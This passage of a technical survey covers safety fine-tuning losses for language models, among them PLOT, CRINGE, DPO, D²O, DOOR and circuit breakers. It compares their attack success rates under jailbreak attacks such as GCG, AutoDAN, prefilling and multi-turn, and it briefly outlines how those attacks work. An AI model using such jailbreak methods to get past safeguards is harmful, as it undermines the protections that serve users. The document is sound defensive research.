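PLOT therefore mostly spreads the model's probability over tokens of many different lengths. This alone would produce random text, so the original loss has to keep the output sensible. The effect is probably similar to label smoothing, an older technique that mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the training target to make a model less confident.

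### PLOT's results under attack

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had already had safety training. They trained on 4,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with added ChatGPT answers. These pairs came from a larger set of about 42,500, which they used to count tokens. The data included both good and bad answers, whereas TA-SFT needs only harmful ones.

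The attacks came from HarmBench, a public benchmark with 400 harmful text requests, a quarter of them for copyrighted material. In the zero-shot attack, another model writes 500 prompts for each request without refining them. In the few-shot attack (SFS), the other model refines its prompts over 50 rounds. GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the request. A separate Llama 2 13B classifier classified the answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.2 3B.

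| Fine-tuning | Zero-shot | SFS | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.18% | 38.42% | 47.17% |
| SFT | 15.38% | 35.35% | 42.26% |
| SFT with PLOT | 11.96% | 30.47% | 40.22% |
| DPO | 8.46% | 25.75% | 30.08% |
| DPO with PLOT | 4.39% | 16.92% | 26.83% |
| AOT | 5.80% | 21.11% | 28.93% |
| AOT with PLOT | 3.96% | 18.57% | 25.54% |

Adding PLOT lowered the attack success rate in all 72 comparisons that Zhu and colleagues made, across three models, six attacks and four fine-tuning methods, which is good evidence that the term helps. The size of the effect is less certain, because they repeated each attack three times on the trained models but drew only one random training set. GCG still succeeded on at least a quarter of the requests in every case. The choice between SFT and DPO made a larger difference than adding PLOT.

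An ablation removed the embeddings by charging 1 for every move between different tokens, regardless of meaning, and its results agree with the first derivation. With DPO, the zero-shot success rate fell from 8.46% to 4.91% without embeddings and to 4.39% with them, so the version without embeddings achieved 87% of the improvement. This share was between 86% and 95% for five of the six attacks, but about half for PEZ, which optimises prompts through their embeddings.

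No experiment tests the second derivation, but training with an exactly uniform target would. If the attack success rate stayed near 4.4%, the preference data would have contributed nothing through PLOT. It isn't obvious why spreading probability out would make a model safer. Perhaps refusals were already the most likely alternative to compliance in these safety-trained models, and became more common as the models grew less confident in a compliant opening. In examples, the trained model does refuse where the DPO model complied.

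PLOT also gave small gains when Zhu and colleagues trained on helpfulness or reasoning data instead. Adding PLOT to DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 67.52% to 68.36%. They take the gains as a sign that PLOT can learn many kinds of preference. The gains also fit the simpler explanation that PLOT applies nearly the same smoothing whatever data its target comes from.

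Zhu and colleagues' comparison with other divergences has similar problems. They replaced the transport distance with JS divergence and ran a smaller zero-shot attack, with 50 prompts per request. The attack's success rate was 8.63% with DPO alone, 5.82% with JS and 4.28% with transport. The semantic information in the embeddings probably doesn't explain much of transport's lead over JS, because the transport version without embeddings also had a rate below 5.82%, although on the larger attack. Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether they tuned the weight separately for JS.

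Training with KL divergence failed when the divergence became infinite. The paper attributes this to the tiny probabilities in a large vocabulary, but the formula for the target suggests a more basic cause. It gives the token with the lowest difference a target probability of exactly zero, while the softmax always gives that token some probability. The KL divergence from the model to the target is therefore infinite for any vocabulary size. Adding a tiny constant to the target would have fixed this, so the failure doesn't show that KL is a worse training signal.

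Adding PLOT to DPO did not noticeably change the quality of ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, was 17.93% before safety training, 13.64% after DPO and 14.06% after DPO with PLOT. The last two differ by less than half of either one's standard deviation. Safety training lowered the win rate by about four points with or without PLOT.

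### AOT: comparing batches of reward scores

Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), one of the methods in the table, applies transport to scores instead of tokens. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, define each response's reward as the log-ratio r that KTO uses to compare the trained model with a frozen reference model. They want the rewards of good responses to be higher than those of bad ones at every quantile, so that the lowest good reward is above the lowest bad one, the median good reward is above the median bad one, and so on.

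For one batch, AOT sorts the n rewards of the good responses, u, and the n rewards of the bad ones, v, and matches them by rank:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AOT}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(u^{(i)}-v^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $u^{(i)}$ and $v^{(i)}$ are the i-th smallest rewards, and h is a penalty that is high when the good response has the lower reward, such as $\log(1+e^{-\beta x})$. On a line, matching by rank gives the transport plan with the lowest total penalty for any convex h. This distance doesn't use token embeddings, so it doesn't measure meaning.

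AOT differs from DPO in which rewards it compares. For example, if the good and bad responses have rewards of 1 and 2 in one pair, and 3 and 0 in another, DPO compares rewards within each pair. The differences are −1 and 3, so DPO pushes hard on the first pair. AOT matches the good rewards 1 and 3 with the bad rewards 0 and 2 respectively, so both differences are 1.

AOT can also use good and bad responses to different prompts, so it could in principle train on the same mixture of Alpaca answers and harmful answers as TA-SFT. Melnyk and colleagues also describe a version for paired data, which sorts each model's log-ratios between good and bad responses and compares the trained model's with the reference model's.

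In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, AOT had lower attack success rates than DPO on all three attacks in the table. But they used a total batch size of 4, so each sorted list was very short. A larger batch would give AOT a more representative sample of the two groups.

### A leash that allows synonyms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for drifting from its starting point, the reference model. This drift is usually measured by KL divergence, which Na and colleagues replace with a transport distance in a method they call Wasserstein policy regularisation. The distance reflects how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the trained model's next-token distribution into the reference model's. How far is measured as the straight-line distance between fixed token embeddings.

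They use an approximation called the Sinkhorn distance. It adds an entropy term that favours spread-out plans, and a short loop of matrix operations can solve it. The solution also gives each token k a number $\phi_k$, which measures how much the distance would grow if the model put slightly more probability on that token. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(p,y)-\beta\sum_t\phi_{y_t}\Big]$$

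where R is the reward for the whole response, β sets the strength of the leash, and $\phi_{y_t}$ is the value for the token generated at position t. KL regularisation has the same form, with $\log(Q_\theta/Q_{ref})$ in place of φ. If the reference model favours "cat", generating "kitten" costs little under the transport penalty and "table" costs more.

The full cost matrix would have one entry for every pair of tokens, so Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and, at each position, each model's 128 most probable tokens, grouping the rest together. Training took 2.5% longer than with KL and used about 79 GB of memory on one GPU instead of 64 GB.

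Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the sign of $\phi$. The loop returns a scaling vector u, which the proof defines as $e^{\lambda\phi}$, where λ is the strength of the entropy setting, so $\phi=\tfrac1\lambda\log u$. The printed result and algorithm have a minus sign, which would reward drifting away. The code presumably has the correct sign, since the measured penalties rose and fell with the KL penalty, with a correlation of 0.92.

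On Gemma 2B, GPT-4o preferred the transport version's answers to the KL version's 61.6% of the time in dialogue and 60.8% in summarisation. On the larger Gemma 7B, it preferred them 53.2% of the time in summarisation, so the advantage may shrink with model size. Total variation, which ignores meaning, won only 37.6% of comparisons against KL in dialogue and 5.2% in summarisation. This looks like much stronger support for embeddings than PLOT's ablation, but the two penalties also differ in how they were computed. Na and colleagues computed the total variation penalty from ratios of probabilities, which they say can make training unstable, and the transport penalty from φ.

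None of these results measure safety. The dialogue data came from HH-RLHF, but Na and colleagues asked the judge only which answer was more helpful. The judge could therefore even prefer compliance with a harmful request to a refusal.

The mechanism suggests that the effect on safety would depend on how the reference model already responds to harmful requests. If it opens its answer with "Sure", a penalty based on meaning would be small for a change to "Certainly" and large for a change to "Sorry", so it would favour rewording the answer over refusing. If the reference model already refuses, the same penalty would favour other refusals over compliance. The method therefore seems better suited to preserving safe behaviour than to creating it, although nobody appears to have tested either case.

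### Safety Optimal Transport: choosing the training data

Transport can also act on the training data before fine-tuning starts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, consider a developer who fine-tunes an already safe model on data that contains some harmful examples. Their method, Safety Optimal Transport, gives each training example a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to one. It moves this weight towards a small set of safe examples, S, and away from a large set of harmful ones, H:

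$$\min_w\;(1-a)\,\text{OT}(P_w,S)-a\,\text{OT}(P_w,H)$$

$P_w$ is the weighted training set, OT is the transport distance, and a is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.5. OT measures how far weight moves between two examples by the cosine distance between their internal representations, taken from the last token in the last layer of the frozen model. Each representation covers the prompt and the response together, so the distance compares whole exchanges and avoids the token-by-token comparison that limits TA-SFT.

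The method then keeps the 80% of examples with the highest weights and runs SFT on them, weighting each example's loss. The loss has no term that penalises harmful output, and the method uses the harmful examples only to identify which training data to drop.

In the main experiments, the training set had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The safe set had 50 examples from the same task, and the harmful set had 5,000 from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful when the task data came from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset. The table also includes DSIR, a selection method that compares counts of words and short phrases in the training data with those in the safe set.

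| Model | Plain SFT | DSIR | Safety Optimal Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.6% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 15.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.9% | 16.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.0% | 32.0% | 27.5% |

Safety Optimal Transport made every model much less harmful than plain SFT did. It also preserved helpfulness on the task. On Llama 3.1, a separate judge's average helpfulness score rose from 3.76 to 3.90 out of 5. But on Qwen3, DSIR, which counts words, was almost as good for safety and took 5 seconds instead of 11 minutes. Transport's advantage over DSIR is clearer in task quality. When Llama 3.1 was trained to classify news articles, its accuracy was 87.6% with plain SFT, 85.9% with Safety Optimal Transport and 75.7% with DSIR.

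The harmful test prompts came from the same Anthropic red-teaming collection as the harmful training examples, so the results show that the method removes the influence of that kind of data. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

Wang, Li and colleagues also ran each half of the objective alone on Llama 3.1. With only the pull towards safe examples, 22.4% of answers were harmful, against 19.7% with both halves. With only the push from harmful examples, the rate was 44.1%, no better than the 42.6% of plain SFT. The pull clearly works, but the benefit of adding the push is uncertain, because removing data at random changed the harmful rate by more than 2.7 points. Dropping a random 20% of the data, which should barely affect safety, lowered the rate by 6.6 points on this dataset and raised it by 7.9 points on GSM8K.

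One of their examples suggests why the push fails on its own. The training data included a request for Taylor Swift's home address and a refusal. The push gave this exchange a low weight, apparently because as a whole it resembled harmful ones. Discarding such examples removes refusals from the training data.

The objective also shows that distance from harm is a poor guide. Without the entropy term, which the method adds for speed, the push is greatest when all the weight is on the one training example with the largest average distance from the harmful set, whatever that example contains. The pull is greatest when each safe example draws weight from its nearest neighbour, so at most 50 training examples would have any weight. Wang, Li and colleagues stop after 250 steps, well before either extreme, and mainly use the weights to rank the examples. When they dropped the lowest-ranked 20% and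 trained on the rest with equal weights, the harmful rate was 20.5%, almost the same as with the full method.

The safe set has to match the task. Replacing the 50 task examples with general safe examples from BeaverTails raised the harmful rate to 54.3%, worse than with no selection. Using a different harmful set made little difference, with a harmful rate of 19.4%. The harmful set had to be much larger than the safe set, but 10 to 50 safe examples were enough for nearly the best results, and a developer can check that many by hand.

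## Contrastive losses that set a harmful response against a better one

Likelihood and distance penalties lower the probability of a harmful response without specifying what should replace it. A contrastive loss supplies an alternative and falls as the model makes that alternative more likely relative to the harmful response. The alternative can be a single token, an answer generated by the model itself, or a refusal from a safer model. This choice affects what the model learns and how much the data costs.

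### CRINGE: an alternative for every token

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, proposed an early loss of this kind for training on text that a model should not produce. For each token y of an unwanted response, CRINGE works as follows:

1. The model computes a score for every possible next token, given the prompt and the unwanted response so far.
2. The program takes the k highest-scoring tokens other than y. The safety experiment used k = 5.
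3. It draws one of these tokens at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. This token, a, is the alternative.
4. The loss compares the scores of the two tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CRINGE}=\log\big(1+e^{z_y-z_a}\big)=-\log\frac{q_a}{q_a+q_y}$$

Good examples get the ordinary SFT loss, and a weight sets how much the CRINGE term counts, as λ does in TA-SFT.

A gradient step lowers the score of y by $q_y/(q_y+q_a)$, raises the score of a by the same amount, and leaves every other score unchanged. This update becomes small once y is much less likely than a, so CRINGE avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent.

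In the four-token example, which penalises "Sure", the outcome depends on which alternative the program draws. For the table, the step size is 1 and the program can draw any of the three remaining tokens.

| Alternative | Chance of being drawn | Change in its score | Chance of a compliant opening afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 75% | +0.67 | 0.90 |
| Sorry | 20% | +0.88 | 0.72 |
| The | 5% | +0.97 | 0.80 |

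Three times out of four, the alternative is the synonym "Certainly", and the chance of a compliant opening stays at 0.90. Averaged over all draws, the chance is 0.86, compared with 0.88 after an unlikelihood step. CRINGE is only slightly better than unlikelihood training at avoiding synonyms on the first step because it draws the alternative from tokens the model already rates as likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is good enough to produce reasonable candidates.

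They partly make up for this by repeating the training. After the first round, the model answers the training prompts again, a classifier labels each answer as good or bad, and the labelled answers join the training data. If the model has merely switched from "Sure" to "Certainly", the classifier can flag the new answers and the next round will penalise them too.

The safety experiment used BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chat model trained on Reddit conversations that often gave toxic replies to toxic comments. Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned it on text labelled safe or unsafe, then prompted it with toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. The table gives the share of replies that each of two judges rated safe.

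| Training | Safety classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The safety classifier had also labelled the model's answers between rounds, so its 99.9% partly reflects training on that classifier's labels. Perspective API, a separate toxicity scorer not used in training, gave the same figure. Replies to ordinary prompts overlapped with human replies about as much as before, with a score of 16.6 against 15.9.

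The experiment tested whether a small model would stay polite when provoked. Some of the safe replies changed the subject, for example by asking about pets. That is a reasonable answer to an insult, but the results don't show how a model trained with CRINGE would respond to a calm request for instructions to commit a crime.

### DPO: the common paired form

Whereas CRINGE chooses a new alternative at each token, direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), compares whole responses. Usually, an SFT model generates two answers to each prompt and people choose the better one. DPO then trains on these pairs without the separate reward model that RLHF needs.

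Let $r_w$ be the log-ratio $\log(Q_\theta/Q_{ref})$, which KTO also uses, for the preferred response and $r_l$ the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes scaled by $\sigma(\beta(r_l-r_w))$. This weight starts at 0.5. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.05 once the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 30, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model's output could degenerate.

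DPO treats the preferred response as good, but in safety data it may only be the less harmful of two bad responses. In that case, training makes a harmful response more likely.

### D²O: contrasting harmful answers with the model's own

This problem led Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, to discard the preferred responses. They had found that many preferred responses in public safety datasets were themselves toxic, and that preferred and rejected ones differed little in harmlessness. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), keeps only the responses that people labelled harmful and contrasts each one with K answers from the model itself:

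$$\mathcal{L}_{D^2O}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i-\alpha\,r_l\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the log-ratio of the i-th sampled answer and $r_l$ is that of the harmful response. The method allows different reference models for the two kinds of log-ratio, but the experiments used the original model for both, with K = 11 and α = β = 0.1.

Duan and colleagues call the loss distributional because it compares the average over a sample of the model's answers with the harmful response. Averaging matters when some samples are bad. Suppose one sample's log-ratio is 20 above that of the harmful response and another's is 20 below. DPO on two separate pairs would give them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so the second sample would have much more influence on the update. If the model had become less likely to produce that sample because it was harmful, DPO would strongly raise its probability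 again. D²O averages the two log-ratios first and gives both samples a weight of 0.5. This example isn't from the paper, but it follows from the two losses and fits the claim that averaging dilutes errors in the samples.

The main experiment started from Alpaca 7B and used about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each paired with one response that humans had labelled harmful. The table gives scores from two reward models, one for harmfulness (lower is better) and one for helpfulness (higher is better). The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to the original Alpaca's.

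| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Preferred to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D²O without the sampled answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on the same data as D²O | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Without the sampled answers, D²O's loss is the same as NPO's, apart from a constant factor. Comparing the two methods therefore shows that adding the sampled answers made the model much less harmful than the penalty alone did. DPO also improved when the model's own answers replaced the human-preferred responses, which supports the complaint about the quality of the human-preferred responses.

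The averaging itself had more mixed results. Compared with DPO on the same data, D²O lowered harmfulness by 1.30 points and helpfulness by 1.29. Because the prompts came from a safety dataset, some of the lost helpfulness may come from appropriate refusals. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 38.7% with D²O and 38.6% for the original Alpaca, whereas SFT on the preferred responses lowered it to 33.2%.

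The harmfulness judge was trained on the same family of data as the models it judged, but two other evaluations support its results. A general reward model trained on different data also ranked D²O first, and two people who rated answers to 200 prompts without knowing their source found D²O's the least harmful. The main experiments did not include disguised requests.

People labelled only harmful responses. To make the answers sampled from Alpaca safer and more varied, Duan and colleagues added instructions, including moral ones, to the prompts. Without these instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, barely below the original 1.36. Generating all the samples before training, instead of some during it, made almost no difference, with a score of −4.21. The method therefore depends on a model that can already answer more safely when instructed to, and trains it to do so without the instructions.

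### When the preferred response loses probability too

A weakness of both DPO and D²O is that their losses can fall while the alternative and the harmful response both become less likely, because the losses depend only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-ratio of the alternative drops from 0 to −20 while that of the harmful response drops from 0 to −50. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the alternative is now about 500 million times less likely.

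Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They produced both kinds by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, so the meaning of the answer barely changed. When they trained the much smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. These figures are averages over ten prompts.

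This happens because a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the model's internal representation at that position. If the output vectors stay fixed, a DPO step on a pair of one-token responses moves the internal representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary.

For illustration, let "No" have the vector (2, 0), "Never" (2.5, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 1). The DPO step moves the representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, 1). With a step size of 1, the score of "No" falls by 1, "Never" falls by 2.25 and "Yes" rises by 1.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only "Yes" gains. Because "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including their negative meaning.

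For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement from internal representations. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the model's representations over the positions of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher centred hidden embedding similarity score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. In experiments that trained on groups of 512 response pairs, groups with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the size of the drop.

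The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most harmful requests and had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They marked refusals as preferred and used a general reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. They then ran DPO with refusal as the only aim. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on new prompts.

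For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO was therefore mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability moved to compliant responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. DPO on pairs from a human-labelled dataset didn't cause displacement.

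A developer who uses a contrastive loss for safety should therefore pair refusals with compliant answers and discard pairs of two refusals. The risk is probably smaller for a model tuned only on Alpaca, which seldom refuses and so would produce few such pairs. However, pairs of two compliant answers can also lower refusal rates, as happened when Razin and colleagues trained only on such pairs.

### Later findings on displacement

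*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with an added SFT term and found that the term largely prevented the likelihood of preferred responses from falling. The study did not test DPO without the term, so it can't show how far the likelihood would otherwise have fallen.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) changes how DPO's loss measures drift from the reference model. DPO takes its measure, KL divergence, from RLHF. Other measures give other losses, each defined by a function of the ratio $Q_\theta/Q_{ref}$. The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if this function has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. For KL divergence, the function is $t\log t$, whose minimum is at about 0.37, so DPO fails the condition. The paper's proposed loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in experiments and was competitive with DPO on standard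 benchmarks. The condition is necessary but not proved sufficient, and the theory describes the best possible solution, not the path that training takes.

The effect of displacement depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A refusal has many acceptable wordings, so lowering the probability of one does no harm if that probability goes to another refusal.

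Timing may matter as well. Wang and colleagues used their probes of negative learning to design versions of these methods that shift the balance during training between making good responses more likely and making bad ones less likely. These versions beat the originals on preference, reasoning and tool-use tasks, but have not yet been shown to do so on safety. Improved losses in general also warrant caution, since *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests.

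### Dual-objective optimisation

A more direct way to keep the refusal likely is to train it with its own loss. DOOR, the method from *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), replaces DPO's single comparison with two separate terms, one for the refusal and one for the harmful answer.

The refusal term is an SFT loss with a change to the prompt. The training program takes the first few tokens of a harmful answer, such as "Sure, here is how to pick a", and appends them to the request. The model then learns to refuse from there. This supplies the mid-answer refusals that TA-SFT's ordinary data mostly lacks. The second term is NPO on the full harmful answer. With $y_s$ for the refusal, $y_h$ for the harmful answer and k for the number of its tokens that the program appends, the loss is

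$$\mathcal{L}_{DOOR}=-\log Q_\theta(y_s\mid p,\,y_{h,1},\dots,y_{h,k})+\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(p,y_h)$$

An SFT term on ordinary Alpaca data accounts for 80% of the total weight and protects other abilities.

DPO trains the refusal less strongly once the gap between it and the harmful answer is wide, even if the refusal is still unlikely, whereas DOOR's refusal term weakens only once the refusal itself has become likely. Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, refusal tokens were less probable in the DPO model than in the original, which is consistent with displacement.

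Their second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal. The weight of the refusal's token at position t is

$$\omega_t=\left(\frac{Q^*(y_{s,t})}{Q_{ref}(y_{s,t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, $Q^*$ comes from a model that has already had safety training, here with DPO, and τ is 5 in the main results. If the DPO model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.32 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the weight is 2. A token that both models find equally likely gets a weight of 1. In practice the weights did emphasise words such as "cannot", though with some noise, and the results changed little with other values of τ.

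Zhao and colleagues safety-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 400 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 Alpaca pairs. The table shows attack success rates for Llama. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoDAN, like GCG, optimises the prompt automatically, and the multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages. The SFT row is for a model trained with the same harmful openings as DOOR but no penalty.

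| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Most of the improvement against prefilling came from learning to refuse after a harmful opening, which SFT alone can teach. The penalty on harmful answers contributed more against GCG and AutoDAN, where it cut their success rate by about a third. W-DOOR's printed formula weights tokens and also applies NPO to each token separately instead of to the whole answer, so both changes may contribute to its further gain.

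These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Zhao and colleagues tested the defended models with GCG and AutoDAN prompts optimised against the original model, but an attacker with access to a defended model could optimise against it directly. The prefilling attack also closely resembles the training. The multi-turn attack succeeded in seven fewer of 94 conversations with W-DOOR than with the original Llama. The drop was larger on Gemma, from 55.4% to 34.7%.

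W-DOOR lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, slightly for Llama, from 57.7% to 57.3%, and more for Gemma, from 53.6% to 50.7%. DPO lowered Gemma's accuracy further, to 47.8%. W-DOOR also raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama refused from 40.9% to 44.0%, while DOOR left it almost unchanged at 40.7%.

### What data each method needs

The contrastive methods differ most in where the alternative comes from. The table includes the distance penalty of Lu and colleagues for comparison.

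| Method | Harmful text | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Up to 1,000 of the model's own answers, flagged by a classifier | None |
| CRINGE | Labelled unsafe text, then the model's own flagged answers | One of the model's five likeliest tokens |
| D²O | About 14,000 answers that people labelled harmful | 11 of the model's answers per prompt, sampled with added instructions |
| DPO | The rejected answer in each pair | The preferred answer to the same prompt |
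| DOOR | 400 answers from a copy of the model trained to be harmful | 400 refusals from the original safe model, checked by hand |

DOOR used few examples, but it started from models that could already refuse. A developer with only an Alpaca-tuned base model would have to get refusals from people or another model, the expense TA-SFT was meant to avoid. D²O suits that developer better because it started from Alpaca, but its data contained 12 responses per prompt, which take considerably more computation to generate and process.

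Better alternatives to the harmful response seem to improve helpfulness more than safety. When Duan and colleagues applied D²O to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and added higher-quality answers that GPT-4o had checked, the harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

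## Contrastive losses on a model's internal representations

An attacker can request the same harmful answer in another language, in unusual capitalisation or as part of a story. A loss on output tokens has to cover each wording through examples or token similarity. A loss on internal representations might cover many wordings at once if the model computes similar vectors for text with the same harmful meaning. Unlike token embeddings, these vectors depend on the surrounding text, so "kill" can have different vectors in a programming question and in a threat.

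Models that behave alike can also differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to several Qwen1.5 models, some of which had earlier been trained on harmful text. Dangerous concepts generally remained more accessible in the middle and later layers of those models, even when they behaved like the others. This is a reason to examine a model's representations, but it doesn't show that changing them makes the model safer.

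### Circuit breakers

The method that later ones build on comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It uses a frozen copy of the model and a copy that it trains with LoRA. Both copies read the same text, and the loss compares their vectors at chosen layers. Let h be the frozen copy's vector for a harmful text and b its vector for a harmless one, with h′ and b′ for the trained copy's vectors. The loss at step t of T is

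$$\mathcal{L}_{CB}=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h,h')\big)+c_r\,\|b-b'\|,\qquad c_s=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big),\quad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

The first term pushes the new harmful vectors away from the old ones until they are at right angles, where the cosine is zero and the term stops pushing. It therefore has a minimum, unlike the objective in gradient ascent. The second term keeps harmless vectors in place, much as the SFT loss on ordinary data protects ordinary answers in TA-SFT. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

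Zou and colleagues applied the method to the Instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the harmful term at layers 10 and 20. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful examples. The harmless examples included general conversations and, for Llama, refusals, so that the model would keep refusing after training. For models like Llama that already refuse, they also removed the requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the answers, because the vectors might otherwise have reflected a refusal instead of compliance. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU.

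The average success rate across ten tests, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. On Llama, the success rate of the prefilling attack fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The training data contained none of these attacks, although Zou and colleagues used some ready-made attack prompts to help choose the method's settings.

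Another of their experiments limits the claim that one harmful meaning stands for many. They trained separate models on six categories of harm and tested each model on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on, but its protection against the others depended on how close they were to that category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The method may cover many wordings of a harm in its training data, but that data still has to include a wide enough range of harms.

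Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and trained small classifiers, or probes, to recognise harmful vectors and stop the answer. Over five tests on Llama, the average attack success rate was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. They set the probe to refuse about as many harmless requests as the circuit-breaker model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information already in the representations. However, the attacks did not target the probe, so its result may be too favourable.

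### RepBend: a larger push without a limit

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the cosine in the harmful term with the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. Their method, RepBend, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{RB}=\tfrac12\|b'-b\|-\alpha\|h'-h\|-\beta\,S+\gamma\,D_{KL}$$

The first two terms keep safe vectors in place and push harmful ones away. The safe texts include ordinary conversations and refusals of harmful requests. S is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the trained model's vectors for harmful requests, whether answered harmfully or refused. Raising S draws these vectors together. The KL term keeps the next-token distributions on safe text close to the original model's.

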